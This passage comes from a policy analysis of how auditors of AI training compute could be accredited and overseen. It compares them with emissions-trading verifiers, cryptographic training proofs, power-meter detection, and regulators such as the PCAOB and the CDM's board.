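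If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own billing and performance records. These are better evidence than the developer's records because the developer did not write them, just as a supplier's invoice is better evidence of coal purchases than a cement plant's own note. They are weaker evidence if the provider and the developer belong to the same company. A regulator may struggle to obtain them, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance. An audit contract could require them to do so, which would avoid some of the legal difficulties.

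Competent auditors would probably catch most careless errors in declared runs and some deliberate understatement. They would have the most trouble with a developer slightly over the threshold, because a small adjustment to the figures could bring the total below it and would be hard to tell from an honest difference in counting.

### Finding a run that nobody has declared

Suppose the cement plant has a second kiln that does not appear in its monitoring plan. A verifier visiting the site might simply see it. If not, the plant would still have bought more limestone and sold more cement than its declared kiln could account for. An undeclared training run leaves fewer traces of this kind:

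| Evidence | Hidden kiln | Hidden training run |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The kiln and its chimney are visible | The chips look the same whatever they are calculating |
| Purchases | Extra fuel and limestone | Chips or rented computing time, which also have other uses |
| Energy use | Extra fuel burned | Electricity use, which shows that chips were busy but may not show why |
| Output | More cement than the declared kiln could make | A model that performs better than its declared compute would suggest |
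| Outsiders' records | Permits and suppliers' accounts | Cloud providers' records and lists of large data centres |
| Staff | Workers who know about the kiln | Engineers who know about the run |

Output is weaker evidence for AI than for cement. The amount of limestone needed for a tonne of clinker hardly changes, but developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute. A surprisingly good model could therefore come from a hidden run or a clever idea. A model that the developer uses only internally might produce no such evidence, yet *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even such a model may fall under the AI Act.

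The strongest method available to an auditor would be to account for the use of all the developer's chips. This is demanding, because a run at the EU's threshold is small by the standards of a large data centre. Consider a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, a size that xAI's Memphis site reached in July 2024. At 40% utilisation, its chips perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they would reach the threshold in:

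10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

That is 0.8% of a year. The developer could also do the same amount of computing by using about 800 of the 100,000 chips all year. To rule out an undeclared run, the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the site's computing time. Faults, maintenance and small experiments could easily take up more than the remaining 1%.

A higher threshold would make this easier. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, mainly so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced models. A run of that size would take the same data centre about 29 days, or 8% of the year, which would be much harder to pass off as maintenance. But the EU would no longer automatically cover models between the two thresholds. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

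Accounting for every chip also requires the auditor to know where all the chips are. An auditor hired to check the report on one model has no reason or right to visit a data centre that the report does not mention. The contract could cover all the developer's computing, but the developer might still leave out a site or train through another company.

The emissions system leaves this kind of problem largely to public authorities. The verifier must check that a plant's report is complete, but a company that runs a plant without a permit will not hire a verifier for it, so the competent authority has to find the plant.

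Public authorities would similarly have to look for undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers and chip sellers to report large sales. Authorities could also map large data centres, using satellite images if necessary, and protect whistleblowers, whom the AI Act already covers. Most of these measures would need new laws or help from other countries, and accreditation would not give an auditor the power to carry them out.

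The fourth premise therefore fails for undeclared runs, which may be the false reports that matter most. A developer determined to escape the rules would probably hide a run rather than declare it and let an auditor examine the records. An accredited audit could still help the authority's search by establishing how much of a known data centre's time was spent on declared work.

### Cryptographic proof of a training run

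Some researchers hope to replace much of the auditor's work on declared runs with mathematical proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model's design. Until recently this looked impractical for large training runs, with one estimate putting the added computation at about 500,000 times that of the training itself.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, propose a cheaper approach that checks only a sample of the work. It has four main steps:

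1. Before training, the developer publishes digital fingerprints of the model's design, its starting parameters and the training data. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data, but changes if anyone alters them.
2. During training, the developer also publishes fingerprints of intermediate results. A device that the auditor has installed on the network cables records fingerprints of the messages passing between the machines.
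3. The auditor picks parts of the run and challenges the developer to prove that it carried them out as declared.
4. The developer repeats those calculations and produces a proof that they match all the earlier fingerprints.

The network device is essential. Without it, a developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a training run that never took place.

Sampling works much better here than it does for an accreditation body. If 5% of the steps in a run did not follow the declared procedure, 100 random challenges would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^100). The accreditation body's 13 checks in the earlier example had a 49% chance.

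Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this would come from making the calculations exactly repeatable, which they normally are not. The researchers think a working prototype is about 36 months away, in mid-2029, and list 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only the main training run of models that use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover models that use only some of their parameters at a time, training by trial and reward, or runs spread over several data centres. Many of the most advanced models involve at least one of these.

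An alternative is to build the checks into the chips, which could log their own activity for inspectors to read. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially designed chips to take six to ten years and object that governments would have to trust the few companies able to make them.

If the cryptographic method worked, the auditor would no longer need to trust the developer's token counts or job records for the main run. Someone would still have to install the network devices, make sure no cable bypassed them, and choose challenges the developer could not predict. The auditor would also have to decide whether a rejected batch of data was a failed experiment, because proving that a calculation took place does not establish whether the rules count it as training. The devices would record nothing at data centres where nobody had installed them.

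## Few auditors, secret sites and rival states

Even if cryptographic proofs reduced how much a compute auditor has to take on trust, governments would still need to know whether the auditor was competent. For accreditation to establish that, there would have to be enough real audits for an accreditation body to observe, and developers and governments would have to let foreign evaluators in.

### How many audits would there be?

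Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It knows of another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might not be. The list ends in mid-2025, so the total is higher now. The field is still tiny compared with emissions trading, where the European Commission counted 8,704 installations and 94 verifiers accredited to check them in 2024, or about 93 installations per verifier.

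Twelve developers trained the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. Seven of the developers are American, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi.

Governments could learn a lot from audits of these models, because Epoch rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch may infer the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

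The number of models should grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the two counts are comparable, that means roughly 20 to 80 new models a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Erben and colleagues recommend, would delay the growth. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. But auditors will not gain many clients if the same few companies train most of the new models.

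### Ten developers, five auditors

Suppose ten developers each need one audit a year, and five auditors do two each. In emissions trading, the accreditation body must watch each verifier at work at least once a year. At that rate, it would see half of all the AI audits, compared with about 2% of the imaginary Irish verifier's work. If it also read the file of each auditor's other audit, it would cover every report in the field.

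This is good for the reports but less useful for judging the auditors, because what assessors learn about a firm depends mainly on how many pieces of its work they see, not on the share they see. If an auditor tends to do one audit in ten badly, the five audits that assessors watch in a five-year cycle have a 41% chance of including a bad one (1 − 0.9^5). If they also examine the files of the other five, the chance rises to 65%. For an emissions verifier with the same failure rate, the 13 checks in the earlier example have a 75% chance. So even after examining all of a compute auditor's work for five years, the accreditation body could know less about its competence than about an ordinary emissions verifier's.

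Some kinds of audit would be rare. Epoch's list includes three video models, from two developers, and no models for images, audio or biology. If video models had their own activity group, most auditors would never have a chance to demonstrate their competence in it.

A small market also makes auditors dependent on their clients. The Irish verifier handles 120 reports a year, so it loses less than 1% of its work if the cement plant leaves. A compute auditor with two clients would lose half of its work if one left. A developer just over the threshold could hint that another auditor would interpret the counting rules more generously.

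The accreditation body would also be in a weak position. If it suspended one of the five auditors, two developers would need a new one, and two of the remaining firms might each have to take on 50% more work. Knowing this, the body might hesitate to call a breach "serious".

Accreditation fees could be a problem if auditors are spread across several countries. In an example with invented figures, an accreditation body needs three specialists, in AI chips, training software and data-centre security, who together cost €600,000 a year. Each auditor does two audits a year at €500,000 each. If one body accredits all five auditors, each pays €120,000 a year, or 12% of its income. If the auditors are in five different countries and each has to apply at home, each pays the full €600,000, or 60%.

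Accreditation bodies may find specialists harder to get than money. Many of the people who understand large training runs work for the developers, or did until recently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. If accreditation bodies applied the same rule to their experts, they would have to turn away many of the best candidates until the period ended, and by then the candidates' knowledge might be out of date.

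### Can public money or a shared body help?

The 2008 regulation already requires Member States to support accreditation tasks that fees do not cover. With public money, an accreditation body could keep its three specialists even if only one auditor applied, and it would lose less by suspending a firm. But the auditor would still depend on its two clients. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce this dependence, and for standard contract terms that stop developers shopping around for a favourable auditor.

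Accreditation bodies are used to having few customers in a field. In 2024, 13 of the 23 countries with accredited verifiers for installations had three or fewer, and Estonia had one. But Estonia's assessors can learn from colleagues elsewhere in Europe who have assessed emissions verifiers for years. In the early years of compute auditing, nobody would have experience assessing compute auditors.

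Countries could share an accreditation body instead of each training its own specialists. This would not be a big change for some governments, since Cyprus, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta reported only foreign-accredited verifiers for installations in 2024. But if a single body accredited all compute auditors, peer evaluators from other countries would never have assessed a compute auditor themselves. They could check the body's record-keeping and its safeguards against conflicts of interest, but might not notice that an assessor had accepted the wrong token count.

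Two or three accreditation bodies would be a reasonable compromise. Each would accredit about two auditors, enough to give its assessors some practice, and the bodies could evaluate one another with help from outside experts. However, the bodies would meet very often, which makes leniency more likely.

EA allows emissions verifiers to be accredited before anyone has watched them work. Doing the same for new AI compute auditors would be riskier in such a small market. In the example, a single audit is a tenth of the year's reports and could concern the most capable model in the world. It would be safer to give new auditors a provisional certificate that covered only audits an assessor attended, until two had gone well. Assessors would have to attend all ten audits in the first year, which is feasible only because there are so few. An auditor with no client for a whole year would be harder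 to deal with, because EA allows no exceptions to yearly witnessing.

So the second premise is plausible if two or three well-funded bodies do the work, but much less plausible if every country's body has to pay for its own experts from fees.

### Visitors in a data centre

Suppose a Danish auditor checks a training run at a data centre in Sweden. An assessor from Denmark's accreditation body watches the auditor, and an evaluator from Portugal wants to know whether the assessor notices mistakes. In emissions trading, the evaluator would stay at the verifier's office and read the files. But an AI developer might not let the evidence leave its site, so the evaluator could find little to read at the auditor's office.

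Developers have good reasons to be careful. Unlike a kiln, a model can be stolen during a visit, because its weights (its parameters) are computer files that can be copied. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), outsiders can use even ordinary access through a programming interface to extract training data or to train a rival model on the outputs.

A compute audit can avoid some of these risks because the auditor needs only the number of parameters and tokens, not their contents. But many developers treat these numbers as trade secrets too. To confirm the parameter count, the auditor also has to open the saved model or trust a program that the developer runs.

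*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* suggests that an auditor who cannot see inside a model might negotiate for more data or computing power instead. For example, a developer that refused to show its training code could rerun extra sections of the training while the auditor timed them. The assessor would have to judge whether this made up for the missing access, which is harder than checking that the auditor followed a standard procedure.

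### Clearance, redaction or a locked room

One way to protect secrets is to admit only evaluators with a security clearance. They could see everything, but the host government would decide who got a clearance and could quietly turn down a strict evaluator. There would also be few to choose from, because EA had only about 15 evaluators for verification at the end of 2025. If a third of them obtained clearance, that would leave five, and perhaps none would know anything about AI.

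If the files were redacted, EA could send any evaluator, but the most important numbers would be missing. Suppose an auditor counts all of a model's parameters when the model uses only some of them for each token. If the developer has blacked out the parameter counts, the evaluator can see that the auditor checked them and that the assessor was satisfied, but can't tell that both were wrong.

The developer could instead disguise the numbers, for example by multiplying the parameter count by a secret number and dividing the token count by the same number. Their product would stay the same, so the evaluator could check the arithmetic, but not whether the auditor had started from the right counts.

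The evaluator could also read the full file in a secure room on the developer's premises and leave without copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditors, in which part of the team sees the most sensitive information on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Without copies, the evaluator could not recheck a page when writing the report a month later, or compare it with another auditor's file. If the accreditation body disputed a finding, EA's council would have to decide without seeing the document.

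The developer would also store the evidence about its own audit. The auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change, but the developer could still claim to have lost the file.

Of these options, reading on site loses the least evidence, as long as the evaluator has enough time. Evaluators could practise at developers that publish the main figures themselves, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. But those audits would be the easiest, so an accreditation body that did well on them might do worse on others.

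### Inside the EU and among allies

Mutual recognition in the EU depends on institutions that other groups of countries mostly lack:

| | Inside the EU | Among allies | Between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | The 2008 regulation, but no duty to have compute audited | Only what a treaty provides | A narrow treaty at most |
| Court | The Court of Justice | None, unless a treaty creates one | None that both sides would trust with their secrets |
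| Public body above the accreditors | The Commission | None | None |
| Organiser of peer evaluation | EA | Global ACI, whose decisions do not bind governments | None likely to get access |

Inside the EU, the main thing missing is a law that requires compute audits or gives them legal effect. Even with such a law, mutual recognition would matter less than it does in emissions trading, where national authorities across Europe receive the reports and have to accept one another's verifiers. Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it could decide which auditors to accept without asking 27 governments to trust one another.

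A Member State might still want to protect its own developer by pressuring its national accreditation body, but it would gain little, because the Commission can demand information from the developer directly. Mistral, in France, is the only EU developer on Epoch's list. The EU's bigger difficulty is that most of the developers are outside the EU, where its assessors would need permission to enter a data centre.

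Allies could agree to give that permission, but without a common court or a Commission, each government could stop cooperating when it became inconvenient. Allies would also need a duty to accept each other's certificates, since Britain's departure from the EU ETS showed that similar rules alone are not enough.

Different thresholds could also cause trouble. The US AI Diffusion Framework, for example, used 10^26 FLOP. An auditor accustomed to that threshold might not look closely at a reported total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although a small error there could matter a great deal in the EU.

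An agreement between allies would also be lopsided. Every EU country has plants in emissions trading, so each government both gives and receives access. But Epoch's list has seven American developers and one from the EU, so European evaluators would want to visit American sites far more often than American evaluators would want to visit European ones. The US government would need some other reason to agree, such as easier entry to the European market for American companies.

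The EU could do without mutual recognition by copying its rules for imported goods and letting American auditors apply to a European accreditation body. CARES, the British certification firm, obtained Dutch accreditation this way. An American developer that wanted to sell in Europe might then admit a Dutch assessor, unless the US government objected.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests another option for highly sensitive computation, a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. An auditor could repeat part of a training run there while an assessor and an evaluator watched. Allies would probably accept this more easily than rivals would, because the developer would have to bring some of its secrets to the site.

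### Verification between rivals

Ten of the twelve developers on Epoch's list are in the United States or China, so an agreement on training compute would miss most of them without those two countries. Neither country would have much reason to trust an auditor that the other had accredited.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system designed for the worst case, in which a government works with all its companies to hide violations and the government checking them wants to steal their secrets. In that case, the national accreditation body might be part of the deception, and peer evaluators would see only what their hosts wanted them to see. Germany's environment agency had a milder version of this problem when it needed China's permission to inspect oilfield projects, and a data centre would be far more sensitive than an oilfield.

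Cankaya replaces trust in the auditor with checks that each side can make using its own equipment:

1. Devices on the network cables record the traffic in and out of the AI servers as digital fingerprints.
2. The rival government receives only the fingerprints, while the data stay at the site.
3. Later, the rival picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated computer system at the site.
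4. Each side's own computers repeat the calculation, and the system releases a result only if they agree.

In this system, the two sides would not have to trust any of the same computer chips, but both would have to trust some simple optical parts, such as glass-fibre splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The system is still a draft design, and Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept it only if it cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%.

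The system can deter cheating without catching every violation. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. If a secret training run were worth €1 billion to a government and exposure would lose it €5 billion (both invented figures), any chance of detection above 20% should be enough. But no court could impose that loss, so the other side would have to, for example by leaving the agreement.

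It would first have to be sure that a violation had happened. A fingerprint might fail to match because of cheating or a faulty cable, and a government protecting its developer would say the cable was at fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, but does not say what these would involve.

### Power meters, inspectors and hidden sites

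A power meter might be a simpler way to detect undeclared training at a known data centre. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same steps, so their electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as ordinary use of a model but had not otherwise tried to hide.

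They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, it also required about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If two rivals monitored 200 clusters of chips and that rate applied to each day's record, they would get about 73 false alarms a year, or more than one a week. They would need a way to investigate these alarms without accusing each other every time.

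Researchers disagree about whether training compute is the right thing for rivals to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute thresholds as a stand-in for more direct limits on dangerous AI, because nobody yet knows how to define those limits well. Cankaya argues that total training compute reveals too little to prevent secret development, and wants evidence about each job the chips run.

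Most of the technology is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly soon. The other three use security features in chips, network devices, and sensors such as power meters. Until these have had a lot more research, a determined state could probably get around them. The UN board reports that expert estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

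*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections are possible now and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA combines records of nuclear material with on-site inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Its inspectors work for an international agency, so a government does not have to rely on auditors its rival has accredited. But inspections take a lot of staff and cannot monitor a site continuously.

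A state could also admit inspectors to every declared data centre and train its model at a secret one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops a device for recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre, explicitly does not address this problem. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help find secret sites. They also look for ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, because a state that is helping a developer hide a training run would also want to keep the staff quiet.

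## Existing AI audit schemes and other ways to oversee auditors

Nobody accredits compute auditors yet, but accreditation bodies already oversee firms that check other things about AI developers.

### Certified management systems

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Schellman, an American assessment firm accredited by the US accreditation body ANAB, issued the certificate. This arrangement resembles the one between the cement plant, its verifier and the national accreditation body.

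ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, sets the requirements for firms that issue these certificates. It builds on the general standard for certifiers of management systems and adds rules for AI, such as what a certifier's auditors need to know about the technology.

A management system consists of policies, responsibilities and procedures. The certifier checks, for example, whether the developer assesses the risks of its AI and has put someone in charge of managing them. One control in ISO/IEC 42001 comes close to covering training compute, because it calls for documentation of the computing resources behind an AI system. But a developer can meet it by listing its chips and data centres. The standard doesn't require a total in FLOP or set a counting method or margin of error. If a developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 2 × 10^25, its certificate could still be correct.

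The scheme could help compute auditing indirectly. Accreditation bodies that use ISO/IEC 42006 have to find assessors who understand AI, and developers may keep more orderly records, which would make them easier to audit.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a notified body, normally an accredited firm, must assess certain high-risk AI systems before a company can sell them in the EU. Few systems need this assessment. The Act lists eight high-risk areas of use, and only biometrics, such as face recognition, can require a notified body. Even there, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess itself, as providers of AI for hiring or schools do. For AI inside a product such as a medical device, the notified bodies that already check the product also assess the AI.

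Member States have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025. But the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so these bodies have had little compulsory work.

The documentation that notified bodies read must describe the computing resources used to train the system. No duty depends on that description, so a notified body has no reason to check it against invoices and job records. The description may also leave out the largest training run. A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model to recognise faces would describe its own adaptation, which might need a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. Only the Commission enforces the rules on the original model, and notified bodies have no role in enforcing them.

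### Six companies choose their own auditors

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) promised to hire outside auditors, but nobody has to approve the auditors they choose. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports.

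On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Their minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor a month before it has the standards it will be audited against. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

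The accord names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured such assurance, but the objection seems right. Even in 2005, when the EU ETS had no common rules for verifiers, each government decided which verifiers to accept.

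Agreeing on who qualifies would be difficult. Shortly before the accord, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety evaluators too close to the leading developers. One example was METR, a non-profit evaluator that had investigated a security incident at OpenAI. One of the lead investigators is married to a man who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. An accreditation body would have a procedure for judging whether such a tie disqualified an auditor, whereas under the accord each company can decide for itself.

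Curi also mentions Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. This resembles peer evaluation among the EU's accreditation bodies, except that the EU forbids those bodies to compete with one another, and the developers are fierce competitors.

The accord's auditors will not necessarily look at training compute. They assess controls for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons, and these controls could all work well at a company that had misreported its FLOP.

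California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does depend on compute, since it applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. It doesn't require an outside audit, so California has not had to decide who may carry one out. Singer and colleagues expect the state to need a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and note that New York and Illinois have followed California's approach.

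### Accredit the firm or certify the person?

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government compared accrediting firms that audit AI with certifying individual professionals, and chose to start with the professionals. It planned to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an AI auditor needs, which could later support a certification or registration scheme.

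The government's main difficulty with accreditation was that accreditation bodies need a standard to assess firms against, and standards for auditing AI are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) similarly calls reliable evaluations of AI systems "notoriously difficult" to construct. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

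This is less of a problem for compute auditors, who check a number with a fairly well-established formula. So it may be better to accredit them separately than to wait for standards that cover every kind of AI audit.

Certifying people makes sense in a new profession, because a person's skills can be tested before any firm has a record. A certified auditor also has a personal qualification to lose. But certifying an auditor does not assess the firm that employs her. If a manager tells her to finish in three days because the client is unhappy, she needs the firm to have rules against such pressure, and someone outside the firm to check that the rules work.

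### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose doing both. They want the organisations that evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme for auditors, with different tiers and specialties. Policymakers would also create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which could revoke accreditations and would need government approval for its standards. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would be helping to design their own supervision, though the need for government approval would limit their influence.

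The paper also grades audits by how much they can establish:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess mainly particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | See more non-public information and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
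| 3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Emissions verifiers of industrial plants all give their opinions with reasonable assurance, so a government knows roughly how far it can rely on them. The grades would be useful for compute audits. A level 1 audit might establish that the developer's compute total follows from its own records. Ruling out a hidden run would take something close to level 4, which nobody can yet provide. If governments accepted one another's compute audits without specifying a level, a developer could satisfy all of them with the weakest kind.

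Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Expiry matters a lot for an opinion on a model's safety, because an update can change how safe the model is overnight. The compute used in a finished run doesn't change, although a developer that trains the model further has to add to the total.

### Three alternatives to national accreditation bodies

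A government could oversee compute auditors without copying the EU's chain of national accreditation bodies. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a UN scheme for climate projects, had one accreditor for the whole world. The United States has a public regulator for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The EU could also do without private auditors and rely on its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

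| | One central accreditor (CDM) | Public audit regulator (PCAOB) | Direct inspection (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditors | The CDM's Executive Board | The PCAOB, which registers audit firms | The Commission, if it appoints outside experts |
| Who inspects | The board's assessment teams visit the auditors | The PCAOB's own staff re-examine parts of audits | Officials or appointed experts examine the model |
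| Who can punish | The board can suspend an auditor or withdraw its accreditation | The PCAOB can fine or bar auditors, and another agency punishes the companies they audit | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict its model |

### The UN's central accreditor

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), climate projects in developing countries earned credits that richer countries could use towards their targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Private firms assessed the project plans and verified the emission cuts. The CDM's Executive Board accredited these firms and decided whether to issue the credits, so it could connect a bad report with the firm responsible. In the EU ETS, that connection depends on a letter from the competent authority to the accreditation body.

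The board was willing to suspend even the biggest firms. In November 2008 it suspended Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the market leader, after a spot check found problems with the firm's internal reviews and staff qualifications. It suspended SGS in September 2009 and TÜV SÜD in March 2010. All three resumed work within about four months. For comparison, the EU countries that reported figures for 2024 recorded one suspension of an emissions verifier in total.

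At best, a central accreditor for compute auditors would see every audit in a very small field. It could afford specialists that most national bodies could not, and auditors would have no other accreditor to choose.

Its main weakness is that no equivalent body exists to evaluate it. If its assessors all misunderstood how to count the parameters of one type of model, every auditor in the world might make the same mistake. Countries would also have to agree on who ran it. Governments nominated the members of the CDM's board, and the United States and China would surely argue over the seats on a board for AI.

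The CDM also shows that good oversight of verifiers can achieve little if the rules they apply are weak. Cames, Harthan and colleagues concluded in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016) that 85% of the projects they analysed were unlikely to have produced real emission cuts that would not have happened anyway. A verifier who followed the rules carefully could still have approved many of those projects.

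### A regulator for auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed despite favourable audits. A firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. It gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't lose a customer when it punishes an audit firm.

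Its inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, and found that it did not in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They select many audits for apparent risk, so the average audit is probably better. Even so, these figures are a better measure of audit quality than the EU's counts of complaints and suspensions.

A regulator like this can also fine auditors. An accreditation body might hesitate to suspend one of only five compute auditors, but a fine would punish the firm without closing it.

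The PCAOB has gained access to audit files even in China, a rival of the United States. For years, China refused to let it fully inspect Chinese audit firms. In 2020, Congress passed a law that threatened to remove the firms' clients from American stock markets, and two years later China allowed full inspections. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reported on. The EU might use access to its own market in a similar way. But a developer's training records may be more sensitive than a company's accounts, and a government might give up access to the EU market rather than let inspectors see them.

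The main weakness of this model for compute is its size. The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, which makes sense when thousands of listed companies need an audit. A separate regulator for five auditors, with its own inspectors, lawyers and investigators, could easily employ more people than the profession it regulated. A small unit inside an existing regulator would be cheaper, but it would have the usual trouble finding specialists.

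Specialists moving between a regulator and the firms it inspects are another risk. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Far fewer people understand large training runs than understand company accounts, so a regulator of compute auditors would find such moves harder to avoid.

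### Direct inspection

If the AI Office checked compute figures itself, no developer would choose or pay its own checker. If a figure proved false, the Commission could fine the developer without first asking an accreditation body to examine the auditor's conduct. Public inspectors could also look for undeclared runs.

The work may be manageable for declared runs. If the AI Office had 20 reports to check in a year, and each needed three specialists for four weeks, the work would take 240 person-weeks, or five or six full-time inspectors. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, though they already have other work. The EU could probably inspect a dozen developers from one office this way, though it couldn't do the same for 8,704 industrial installations.

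The Commission's legal powers are less certain. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The article doesn't mention entering a data centre to inspect chips and job records, and most of the relevant data centres are outside the EU. If the Commission relied on outside experts, it would also have to decide which ones were competent and independent enough, which is what accreditation is meant to establish.

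The main weakness is that each government would have to repeat the work, which mutual recognition is meant to avoid. Japan, for instance, might have no reason to distrust the AI Office's figure, but it would have no right to see the file or evaluate the inspectors. If it wanted its own assurance, it would have to send its own inspectors, and a developer selling in ten countries could face ten inspections of the same training run.

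### An illustration: two hosts and public inspectors

Accreditation and public inspection could be combined. The following EU scheme illustrates how, but no one has proposed it and its figures are invented.

1. The Commission turns its guidelines on training compute into binding rules. A developer needs an audit if it reports between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for a model. Developers that report more than 10^25 have already accepted the extra duties, so they have little reason to understate the total. There are 20 audits a year.
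2. Two national accreditation bodies host the scheme for the whole EU. Auditors from any country may apply, as under the EU's carbon charge on imports, but a lottery decides which host assesses them.
3. The hosts accredit five auditors. A public fund assigns each audit to one of them at random, so the developer can't choose. Each auditor does four audits a year, and a host's assessors attend two of them.
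4. Inspectors from the AI Office repeat four of the 20 audits without seeing the first auditor's conclusions. They spend the rest of their time looking for undeclared runs.
5. If the inspectors find that an auditor was careless, they send the evidence to its host, which has three months to act. The Commission deals with the developer.

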